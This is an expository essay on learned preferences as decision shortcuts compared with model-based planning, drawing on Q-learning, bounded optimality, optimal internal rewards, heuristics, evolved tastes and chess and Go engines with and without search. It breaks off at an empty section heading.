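# Learned preferences as decision shortcuts, and the weighing of immediate reward against long-term outcomes

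## What a learned preference is and how it replaces planning

A learned preference is a disposition, acquired from experience, to favour one option over another without working out the consequences again. Most drivers have a learned preference for one side of the road, which leaves their attention free for pedestrians at home but can put them into oncoming traffic abroad. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) use the example of driving abroad in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* to show where such dispositions fail. The alternative is planning, in which the driver predicts what each manoeuvre would lead to and judges those results by what matters now.

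Psychologists argued over these two ways of choosing for much of the twentieth century. One camp held that a rat learns a maze only because reward strengthens connections between situations and responses. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns a map of the maze and consults it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the classic evidence for Tolman's view. Rats that had wandered through a maze without finding any reward later learned the way to a rewarded spot faster than newcomers did, so they had learned something about the maze without reward. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how systems learn from reward which actions to take, later gave both ideas an exact form.

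### Valuing an action from memory, and from a model

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a rat, a person or a program. At each step it is in some state, which is the situation as far as the agent can perceive it, and it picks one of the available actions. The state then changes and the agent receives a reward, a number it learns from. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1.

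An agent can get hold of an action's value by remembering how the action has turned out. A cached value is a stored number of this kind, which the agent uses without consulting any model of the world. The best-known rule for keeping it up to date is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the cached value of action a in state s. The agent takes the action, receives reward r and reaches a new state s′. It looks up the highest cached value among the actions a′ available there, multiplies it by γ and adds r. The sum is a new estimate of the action's value. The bracket contains the difference between the new estimate and the old one, called the prediction error. The agent then changes the cached value by a fraction α of this error, where α is the learning rate.

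To measure the full consequences of an action, an agent would have to wait for every later reward to arrive, which, as Dolan and Dayan point out, is usually impossible. The term with the maximum replaces those rewards with the stored prediction for the next state. The drawback is that the agent learns one cached value partly from another.

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that these numbers converge on the correct values with probability 1, even if the agent has no model of its world. The result holds if the world has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps a separate entry for every pair of state and action and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

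Planning reaches the same quantity from the other side. The agent estimates an action's value by predicting its consequences with a model of the world and evaluating them now:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) [ R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. P(s′ | s,a) is the probability, according to the model, that the action leads there, and R(s′) is what arriving there is worth to the agent at present. The Q values on the right come from the same calculation carried one step further, which repeats until the agent reaches an end state or stops looking ahead. The tree of possible futures grows quickly. With two actions in every state, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead has 1,024 sequences of actions to compare, and one that looks 20 steps ahead has over a million, while an agent with a cache only looks up two numbers, one for each action. Dolan and Dayan describe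 this as replacing computation with memory. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan treat it as a trade-off between the simplicity of using a cache and the planner's more flexible and efficient use of experience.

### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. One gives juice worth 10 and the other gives water worth 4. Nothing follows a press except the drink, so the term with γ drops out. With α = 0.1, the update rule moves a lever's cached value a tenth of the way towards the reward just received. Both values start at 0. The first press of the juice lever brings its value to 1, the second to 1.9, and the third to 2.71. After 50 presses it is 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 9.95. Fifty presses of the water lever bring its value to about 3.98. From then on, the agent correctly chooses the juice lever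 by pressing whichever lever has the higher value.

Then the juice spoils and is worth 0. A planner with this information calculates 0 for juice and 4 for water, and switches immediately. An agent with only cached values still has 9.95 for juice and 3.98 for water, so it presses for juice. Each press reduces the cached value of juice by a tenth, to 8.95, then 8.06, and so on down to 4.28 after the eighth press. The ninth reduces it to 3.85, below the value of water, and the agent switches to water. By then it has missed water worth 4 on each of nine presses, a total loss of 36.

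Neither a warning nor a sip of the bad juice from a cup would have helped this agent, because the rule changes only the entry for the action the agent has just taken. Dolan and Dayan write that cached values depend on past rewards and are detached from the outcomes they predict, so the agent can learn new values only through direct experience. A planner that knows which lever the juice comes from can adjust after a warning or a single sip anywhere. But until it learns that the juice is spoiled, it presses the lever just as persistently as the other agent.

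The count of nine depends on the learning rate. At α = 0.5 the agent would waste only two presses, but if the lever's rewards varied, each lucky or unlucky press would swing the estimate wildly. A rate of 1/n on the nth press makes the cached value a plain average of the rewards from all presses so far. That rate satisfies both conditions on sums in the convergence proof, but the agent would need 76 bad presses before its average fell below 4, so a rate that suits a stable environment does badly in a changing one.

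Such an agent can have more trouble detecting improvements than declines. If the juice stays fresh and the water improves until it is worth 20, an agent that always presses the lever with the higher number will never find out, because the water lever's entry changes only when the agent presses that lever. The proof therefore requires the agent to keep trying every action.

Pressing the juice lever can also stop being worthwhile because the juice loses its value or because the lever stops delivering it. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe both changes as tests of Tolman's idea that an animal links an action to its outcome. A rat that does so should press less when it no longer wants the food, and should stop when pressing no longer produces it. In the planning formula, the first change is to R and the second is to P, and a planner can revise either without changing the other. An agent with only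 a cache can't tell the two changes apart, because in both cases a press is followed by nothing good.

Real agents can combine planning with cached values. Suppose the two levers are behind a door and γ is 0.9. Opening the door yields no reward, but its cached value rises towards 0.9 × 9.95, about 8.95, because the juice lever is behind it. An agent could plan one step, through the door, and then use the levers' cached values instead of predicting what each would deliver. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes a model in which the agent plans along the branches where planning is most likely to help and uses cached values for the rest of the tree. This makes large problems manageable. But planning corrects outdated values only as far ahead as the agent looks, so when the juice spoils, the agent at the door still values the juice lever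 at 9.95.

People have few learned preferences to rely on in a wholly unfamiliar situation. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports an experiment in which people solved problems on maps that were fully visible and never repeated. Methods that depend on a long period of learning are unlikely to explain how they solved them.

### Habits are not quite cached values

A habit is an action that a situation triggers and that continues unchanged when its outcome becomes more or less valuable. Psychologists detect habits by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the action continues. By this test, the agent with the cache appears to be acting from habit for nine presses, and many theorists have treated habits and cached values as the same thing. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), for instance, build their model of the habit system from cached values in *Speed/Accuracy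 Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The definitions differ, though, because a cached value is an estimate of worth that the agent compares with other estimates and lowers after a disappointing outcome, while a habit in the strict sense need not involve any estimate.

Gillan and colleagues recruited 90 people online to test whether habits are the same as reliance on cached values. Participants paid a cent per choice to win coins, in a game where each option led to its usual coin box 70% of the time and to the other box otherwise. After winning a coin by the unusual route, someone who goes by past reward repeats the choice, while a planner switches to the option that more often leads to the box that paid. Later, one kind of coin became worthless. People whose earlier choices had shown more planning were better at not paying for it (p = .003), but the researchers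 detected no relation between this ability and how strongly past reward alone had driven a person's choices (p = .945). A correlation cannot establish what produces habits, and failing to detect a relation is weaker than showing there is none. Still, the finding fits the possibility that some apparent habits reflect weak planning rather than a strong cache. The worthless-outcome test alone cannot rule that out, which is reason enough not to treat "habit" and "cache" as synonyms.

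### An estimate, a taste and a record

So far we have treated the preference for the juice lever as an estimate of what pressing it brings. If the juice spoils, that estimate is wrong. Such estimates are the main subject of disputes over whether the benefits of shortcuts outweigh their drawbacks, when an agent should stop and plan, and how stored values go out of date.

People also use "learned preference" to mean a taste or goal that someone has come to hold for its own sake. An agent may have grown to like juice, for example. Liking juice is not a prediction, so nothing that happens at the lever can prove it wrong. A planner does not need cached values for its actions, but it still needs R, a standard for judging the outcomes it predicts, so planning does not remove tastes. Experience may have shaped that standard too, and the standard can shift with need, since water is worth more to a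 thirsty agent. The claim that learned preferences are an agent's values, and not shortcuts towards them, makes sense for tastes but not for a cached value such as 9.95.

An agent may also keep a record of what somebody else wants. For example, a household robot has learned to bring its owner juice every morning, and one day the owner goes off juice. The robot's record is now wrong, although the juice, the lever that dispenses it and the robot have not changed. The robot cannot discover the error by checking whether the lever still works, because the owner determines whether the record is right. Arguments about using a person's immediate approval as the reward concern records of this kind. So does part of the argument about when an agent should override what it has learned, because an agent can hold an accurate record of a wish that its owner has since dropped.

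### Two questions and four views

An agent can be right about whether to act on a stored preference or work out the consequences afresh, yet badly misjudge how much reward now should count against outcomes later. Immediate reward arrives at or just after the choice, and it includes the satisfaction of a learned preference and another person's approval. The long-term outcome is the state of affairs that the choice eventually brings about, judged by the standard the agent is meant to serve. Suppose the spoiled juice still tastes sweet but makes the agent ill the next day. If the reward is the taste, every press still yields 10, so the cached value never falls, and a planner whose R registers only taste does no better. Raising γ helps if the agent neglects the illness because a low γ shrinks it to almost nothing, but not if the reward never includes any signal of the illness.

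There are four main views on when learned preferences should guide action. The first is that an agent should normally act on them, because they condense more experience than it could review when choosing and take almost no effort to use. Defenders of planning answer that outcomes are what matter, so the agent should reason from them and give a stored preference no authority of its own. Keramati and colleagues represent a third view, that the agent should decide case by case, planning when the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time planning takes. The fourth view is that some learned preferences are what the agent values, rather than stand-ins for something else. An agent that overrides those for the sake of a better outcome needs some other standard of "better", which it may not have.

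## The case for acting on learned preferences

The simplest argument for acting on learned preferences is that it takes less computation than planning. With 10 options at every step, looking six steps ahead means comparing a million sequences. An agent that compares a thousand sequences a second would need almost 17 minutes to make a single choice, while an agent that has stored its preferred action needs only one lookup.

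Besides saving effort, a learned preference can contain information that the agent has no other way of getting. It can also make up for poor planning, and it can be a better predictor than a calculation based on a few observations.

### Counting the time spent choosing

Planning may give better answers than a stored preference but take longer, so comparing the two requires a standard that accounts for time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose one called bounded optimality. They start from the classical definition of a rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. No real agent can do this except in very simple environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program might find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.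 An agent could first work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time and is often harder than the original choice.

Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) the average utility that program l achieves on that machine across a set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

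l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

where "argmax" means the program that makes V largest. The machine can run every program in the comparison, so there is always at least one that meets the standard. Slow programs get no special penalty, because the world moves on while they run and their scores already reflect this. Finding the best program can still be very hard, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know it for chess on an ordinary computer.

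They do find the best program for simpler tasks, such as a machine that must read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They assume the program can draw on a fixed set of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a known average reward q. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the procedure with the highest q that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the reward by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest q − ct.

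Suppose that consulting a stored preference takes 0.1 seconds and gives an average reward of 0.6, while planning takes 5 seconds and gives 0.9. If each second of delay reduces the reward by 0.1, the preference is better, by 0.59 to 0.4. If each second reduces it by 0.02, planning is better, by 0.8 to about 0.6. Suppose instead that delay has no penalty, but the agent must act when a signal comes, which is equally likely at any moment in the next 10 seconds. An agent that only plans has an even chance of finishing, so it averages 0.45, and one that only consults its preference averages about 0.59. An agent that consults its preference first and then plans for as long as it can averages 0.74. Bounded optimality therefore supports having a stored answer ready, but it doesn't favour stored answers in general, because on a fast enough machine the best program may plan nearly every time.

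### Tastes in place of missing knowledge

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why natural selection produced tastes for the means of leaving descendants, such as food and sex. Someone who wanted only to leave descendants, and understood what that takes, would eat for that reason alone. Saving time doesn't explain why people enjoy eating. An evolved taste isn't strictly a learned preference, since no individual acquires it from their own experience. But the successes and failures of earlier generations shaped it, so it can reflect facts that the individual doesn't know.

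According to Samuelson and Swinkels, an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would leave more descendants if it valued only leaving descendants. Natural selection can't easily produce such an agent. Mutations can readily make an animal like carrots a little more or less, and the more successful taste will spread even though the animals know nothing about vitamin A. Building that knowledge into a brain is far harder. Individuals can't work it out for themselves either, because nobody lives long enough to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births.

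In their model, an animal can accept an option, such as a meal, or reject it. Its chance of surviving to reproduce is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. The animal has only imperfect signals of p and q, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. It values survival at 1 and the act of eating at y, so it eats whenever δ + y is greater than 0. The value of y that gives the animal the best chance of survival satisfies

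E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The left-hand side is the true average advantage of eating when the animal is exactly undecided. If eating is better on those occasions, a slightly stronger taste for food would improve the animal's chances, and if eating is worse, a slightly weaker one would. However valuable food is, an animal needs no taste for it if eating and not eating are equally good, on average, whenever the animal judges them to be.

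In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is a random number between 0 and 1. When eating and not eating seem equally good, eating is in fact better by 1/6 on average. The best taste is y = 1/3, which raises the animal's chance of survival from 50% to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would survive about 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up for only part of the missing knowledge.

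Tastes should therefore be strongest where an agent's judgement is least reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why a steak on the grill is harder to resist than meat that has yet to be hunted. A hunter who thought a trip too dangerous was often right, because people can observe where game and hazards are. Someone who thought it safe to leave available food uneaten was more likely to be wrong, because famine could follow years of plenty.

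Samuelson and Swinkels explain the persistent fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and the others see no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat one fall ill and stop. People who wrongly trust the swamp keep going back until it kills them, so a fear that persists after safe visits is worth having. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a stylised model and everyday examples, and Samuelson and Swinkels don't test them against data.

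### Giving an agent a different reward

The designer of an artificial agent has a similar problem. The designer judges the agent by some standard, such as how many worms a simulated bird eats, and usually gives the agent that same standard as its reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward would lead the agent to do best by the designer's standard. This is the optimal reward problem:

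r* = argmax E[ F(h) ], over all r in R

R is the set of rewards the designer could give the agent. The history h is everything that happens to the agent over its lifetime when it learns from reward r, and F(h) is the designer's score for that history. E is the average over the environments the agent might face. Since R includes the designer's own standard, the best reward in R can't do worse than that standard and might do better.

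Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and one has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can see the whole grid and learns a model of it, but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If eating is its only reward and the worm is farther away than it can plan, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random.

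The researchers then added to the bird's reward a bonus for actions it had not taken recently in the same place. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. For each planning depth, they searched for the weights on eating and the bonus that led the bird to eat the most worms. At intermediate depths, the new reward helped a lot because it made the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases, the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

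The new reward made no difference at a depth of zero, since a bird that doesn't plan moves at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depths of eight or more, where the bird could plan a route to the worm from anywhere in the grid. An agent that already behaves as well as possible by the designer's standard can't gain from a different reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents in general can't gain from one either.

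An agent that plans far ahead can still be limited in other ways. In another experiment the bird had no effective limit on its planning but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. With the designer's reward it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. Singh and colleagues, who describe the same set-up, explain that the bird got stuck because its model wrongly predicted food where the bird had found it before. The best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With this reward the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps, compared with about every nine for a bird that kept track of where it had already looked. Reward shaping, which adds rewards that speed up learning but leave the best behaviour unchanged, could not have had this lasting effect.

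The researchers, not the birds, discovered the value of novelty in these experiments, by simulating birds with many different rewards and counting the worms they ate. An internal reward can spare an agent difficult calculations, but someone has to do a lot of work beforehand to find that reward.

### When a simple rule is more accurate

In the arguments so far, stored preferences make up for something an agent lacks, such as time, knowledge or the ability to plan. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when gathering information and computing take no time or effort.

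Their explanation is statistical. An agent that learns from a sample of experience would have reached a different estimate from a different sample. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of all these possible estimates. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The expected squared error of a prediction is

error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the variation that no method could predict.

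Suppose an agent has visited ten orchards three times each and is deciding whether to return to one of them. The fruit it finds in an orchard varies between visits with a standard deviation of 6. Five of the orchards yield 2 more than the overall average and five yield 2 less. If the agent uses only its three visits to that orchard, its estimate has no bias and a variance of 36/3, or 12, so its expected squared error is 12. If it uses the average of all 30 visits, the bias is 2 but the variance is only 1.2, so the expected squared error is 2² + 1.2, or 5.2. The cruder estimate is better, even though it ignores which orchard the agent is considering. With 20 visits to each orchard, the separate averages are better, with an error of 1.8 compared with about 4.2 for the overall average.

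Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern in London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched the samples better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted new observations.

They also report a comparison across 20 data sets between multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the available clues together, and a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people, take-the-best goes through the clues in order of how often each has been right and stops at the first one that separates the two. Take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than regression, even though it looked up only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

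These results support simple rules, but many cached values are not simple in this sense, because a cache with a separate entry for every action in every situation can contain many numbers. Daw, Niv and Dayan point out that planning uses experience more efficiently, so a planner may be more accurate than such a cache when both are new to a task. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument is strongest for a broad preference that draws on many cases and ignores the details of each, such as avoiding food that smells rotten. It gives little support to a cached value learned from three presses of a lever.

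### The taste for sugar

Critics object that all these arguments assume a stable environment, and that a learned preference can become harmful when the environment changes. The human taste for sugar, though largely innate, illustrates the problem. When sweet food was scarce, people who ate it whenever they found it gained energy they needed. In a supermarket, the same taste leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

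Samuelson and Swinkels' example of the undecided animal shows how much harm an outdated taste can do. Suppose food becomes plentiful and the animal's chance of surviving without the meal rises from 1/3 to 2/3, while its impression of that chance remains random. The best y is now −1/3, a mild aversion to eating. An animal that still has the old taste survives about 60% of the time, compared with 67% for one with no taste for food. Before food became plentiful, the same taste raised the animal's chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points.

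Following a learned preference takes little thought but can still lead to poor choices. Russell and Subramanian judge a program by how well it performs over a particular set of environments. Always reaching for sugar may score badly once that set includes supermarkets, even though it is still quicker than thinking about next year's health.

Some preferences stay useful when the environment changes because they are less specific. Sorg and colleagues built one grid with a dark room in which the bird could not tell exactly where it was, and another with a fan that blew it away from the worm. In both, the best reward they found penalised actions whose results the bird's model predicted poorly, so the bird took the long way round. When the researchers used the dark-room reward in the windy grid, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under the reward tuned to that grid and 0.034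 under the designer's reward. Avoiding places where predictions fail helped in both grids, although the grids were small and the researchers call the result preliminary. The designer can also let the reward change. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for improving an internal reward during the agent's lifetime.

A fixed preference can even prepare an agent for a change if similar changes occurred while the preference was forming. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of each agent's life. Of the 54,000 rewards they tried, the best one encouraged agents to open boxes even when they found nothing to eat. These agents learned where the boxes were and how to open them, so they were ready when the food appeared. But the researchers chose this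 reward for its results over whole lifetimes, including the change, whereas the taste for sugar evolved before there were supermarkets.

When the environment changes, a rule that suited the old one may be badly biased, and more old data won't correct it. A flexible calculation can't rely on the old data either, so the agent has only a few recent observations to use. Simple rules often do best when observations are few, so the agent may still be better off with a simple rule, but it should be one learned from the new environment.

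Defenders of learned preferences can accept all of this, because they claim only that a preference can fit the environment in which it formed. Gigerenzer and Brighton similarly regard simple rules as accurate or inaccurate only in relation to an environment, and they construct one where take-the-best does worse than a more elaborate version of itself. On this view, the harm that sugar does today doesn't show that a taste for it was useless when sugar was scarce. A planner that values sweetness for its own sake has the same problem now that sugar is plentiful.

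This reply defends the claim but makes it harder to apply. Someone craving cake needs to know whether present conditions resemble those in which the taste evolved, but the craving feels the same either way. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend treating a strong urge as evidence and asking how much weight it deserves. A pregnant woman has reason to take her cravings seriously even if she can't explain them, because selection has favoured tastes for nutrients that the fetus needs. Someone who can buy food all year has much less reason to follow an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter.

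## The case for planning from outcomes

Someone who craves cake can't tell from the craving whether it still serves its old purpose. Defenders of planning argue that the person can decide without knowing this, by considering what eating the cake would lead to today and treating the craving only as evidence of how much they would enjoy it.

### A stored value without its reason

Most actions matter because of what they bring about. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the example of someone who wants chocolate. This person wants to drive to the supermarket to buy some, so they want to get into the car, so they pocket the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. Driving there and having the keys no longer serve a purpose, so the person takes the keys out again and orders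 a chocolate pizza.

Yudkowsky calls the wish for the keys an instrumental value, because it depends entirely on what the person expects the keys to lead to. A terminal value doesn't depend on further consequences. He separates the two with a simple decision rule, in which outcomes have utilities and actions have only expected utilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o of action a. In his example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and the utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so these are also the expected utilities of giving it and withholding it. The calculation assigns no value to penicillin itself. If she turned out to be allergic and penicillin would cut her chance of survival to 0.1, its expected utility would fall to 0.1 and the rule would favour withholding it.

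Instrumental values reappear once the agent has to plan in stages. If having the keys nearly always leads to being able to drive, the agent can plan how to get the keys without thinking through the whole journey each time. Yudkowsky regards this as purely a computational shortcut, which the agent should drop wherever the usual connection fails. For example, getting into a car is normally a sensible goal, but not if it means ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

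A stored value makes such failures hard to notice. Suppose an agent values its keys at 9 because they once gave it a 90% chance of chocolate worth 10. If it has kept only the 9, it can't tell that the number depended on chocolate, so news about the shop doesn't change the keys' value, just as a warning about the spoiled juice didn't change the value of the lever. Yudkowsky suspects that people are often in this position, because we probably don't store how we came to value things. We have to reconstruct it by asking whether we would still want one thing if it didn't lead to another.

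An agent could store the reason along with the number, for example by noting that the keys are worth 9 as long as the shop has chocolate. That would solve the problem here, but the note is a small part of a model of the world, and checking it is a brief form of planning.

The argument assumes that the agent's beliefs are reasonably good, since a planner that misses the radio bulletin will still drive to the shop. Yudkowsky also argues that an agent that cared only about leaving descendants would still eat, even if it didn't value eating for its own sake, because eating would be a means to that end, just as opening a car door is a means to getting into the car. This holds for an agent that understands nutrition, but not for the animals that Samuelson and Swinkels describe, which have to rely on taste.

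### Situations with nothing stored

Cached values come from experience, so an agent in a new situation may have none. A planner can still combine what it knows about the parts of the situation, as people did when they solved problems on maps they had never seen. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on planning in brains and machines, gives the example of a person who thinks of eating a salty cracker and predicts that it will provide salt. The brain then judges this prediction by how much salt the body currently needs. Someone who is short of salt for the first time can therefore want the cracker without having learned by trial and error that crackers help.

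A table of cached values has no entry for a new situation, but a neural network can estimate its value from patterns it learned elsewhere. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well such estimates work in new situations. They trained a network to copy the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that searches through possible continuations. The network picks moves without searching. They then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish.

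The network came third of the six players in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. It went from 115 rating points ahead of the middle version of Stockfish to 124 behind, although the goal of the game was the same. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The Horde result is weaker evidence for planning, because the opposing engine had the rules of Horde built in and the network had no information that the goal had changed.

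Against players on the website Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If they are right, the weakness of stored judgement in new situations shows up mainly against an opponent that plans.

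### Game programs with and without search

Board games allow a more direct comparison, because a program can either play the move its network rates highest or use the same network to guide a search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned entirely by playing against itself. For a given position, its network assigns each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. To search, the program repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the chance of winning. Each move's value is the average of the estimates from the positions it led to.

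*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports Elo ratings of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Yet the network was a strong player, rated only 89 points below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

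Search has also helped chess programs, though by very different amounts. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs similar in design to AlphaGo Zero, with and without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives figures for a program built with limited computing power, and *CHSM8* (2026) gives them for a program called ChessLFM. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports the effect of adding search to a much weaker network.

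| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain | Amount of search per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Limited-compute chess program | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |
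| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 | 3 moves deep | *CHSM8* |
| Weaker chess network | 1,467 | 1,469 | 2 | 100 simulations | *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* |

Ratings from different sources depend on different opponents, so only the gains are roughly comparable.

Ruoss and colleagues also built a network that plays well without search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and most of the positions were new to it. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, possibly because people often resign lost games while programs play on. In winning positions, the network gave several moves almost the same top score and sometimes switched between plans, which could keep it from winning. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, so some of the moves still came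 from an engine that searches.

Stockfish had also done a great deal of planning in advance. The network learned from about 15 billion values that Stockfish had calculated by searching, which would take one processor roughly 8,864 days. Even so, the network rated 2299 in a tournament, while Stockfish rated 2711 with the same thinking time it had used to calculate those values. Because a network of this kind relies on past planning, its success shows that planning can be done earlier, but it doesn't show that planning can be skipped.

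Later networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played with search. Without searching, the network reached a rating of 2466, on a scale where the network from Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299. When the Leela project used the new network inside its full engine, the engine gained more than 100 points and won three tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Better learned judgement therefore strengthened the planner without replacing it, and the top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026.

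But good stored judgement can beat planning that relies on poor judgement. In *CHSM8*'s tests, the smallest network from Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2403 and took 8 milliseconds per move, while ChessLFM with search had a rating of 2001 and took 759 milliseconds.

A network may be able to learn strong judgement without training on the results of search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for an online strategy game directly on its wins and losses against itself. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it appears to choose its moves without search. In Stratego, another game with hidden information, the first program to play better than any human did use search during play, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). The evidence from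 games supports using planning to improve on a given set of learned preferences, but it doesn't show that every planner beats every agent that relies on them.

### A laboratory task in which planning earned nothing

The coin game that Gillan and colleagues used is a version of a standard task for telling planners from people who go by past reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) presents the original task as a game about space travel, with two spaceships in place of the options and two planets in place of the coin boxes. Each ship again reaches its usual planet 70% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

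The researchers simulated agents that combined the two methods in different proportions:

Q = w Q(planning) + (1 − w) Q(cached)

An agent with w = 0 chose its ship using only cached values, and one with w = 1 chose only by planning. The researchers checked whether agents with a higher w collected more treasure, and found almost no relation at any combination of learning rate and randomness in the agents' choices. Researchers could use the task to detect whether someone was planning, but planning earned little or no extra treasure.

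Planning gives a small advantage partly because the two methods differ only in how they choose the ship. With two aliens on each planet, both planets usually have a reasonably generous one. If the aliens' chances of giving treasure are spread evenly over their range, the best alien on the better planet has a chance only about 0.13 higher, on average, than the best alien on the other. Ships go astray 30% of the time, so picking the right ship raises the chance of treasure by just (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.13, or about 0.05. An agent using cached values often picks the right ship anyway, so the planner's advantage is even smaller.

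Kool and colleagues identified five features that held planning back, and changed all of them:

- They widened the range of rewards, so that a good choice was worth more.
- They made the rewards drift faster, so that slowly updated values fell behind. If the drift was too fast, however, neither method could learn anything useful.
- They made every ship fly to the same planet each time, so that a plan always reached its target.
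- They left one alien on each planet, which removed the second choice that had made up for a bad first one.
- They replaced treasure-or-nothing with a varying number of points, so that a single visit revealed what an alien was currently worth.

The new task also had two pairs of ships, with one ship in each pair going to each planet. A planner that finds a rich planet using one pair can immediately choose the ship in the other pair that goes there, while an agent with only cached values has to learn about each pair separately.

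With all five changes, the link between planning and reward in the simulations was about 230 times as strong. No single change had much effect by itself, and one slightly weakened the link. In a later experiment with 406 people recruited online, about half played the original task and the rest played the new one. The new task rewarded planning in people too, and those who played it planned more than those who played the original. This supports the view that planning is worth the effort when the options differ a lot, the world changes at a moderate pace, and the agent can reliably reach the outcome it chooses.

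### How much a limited planner can achieve

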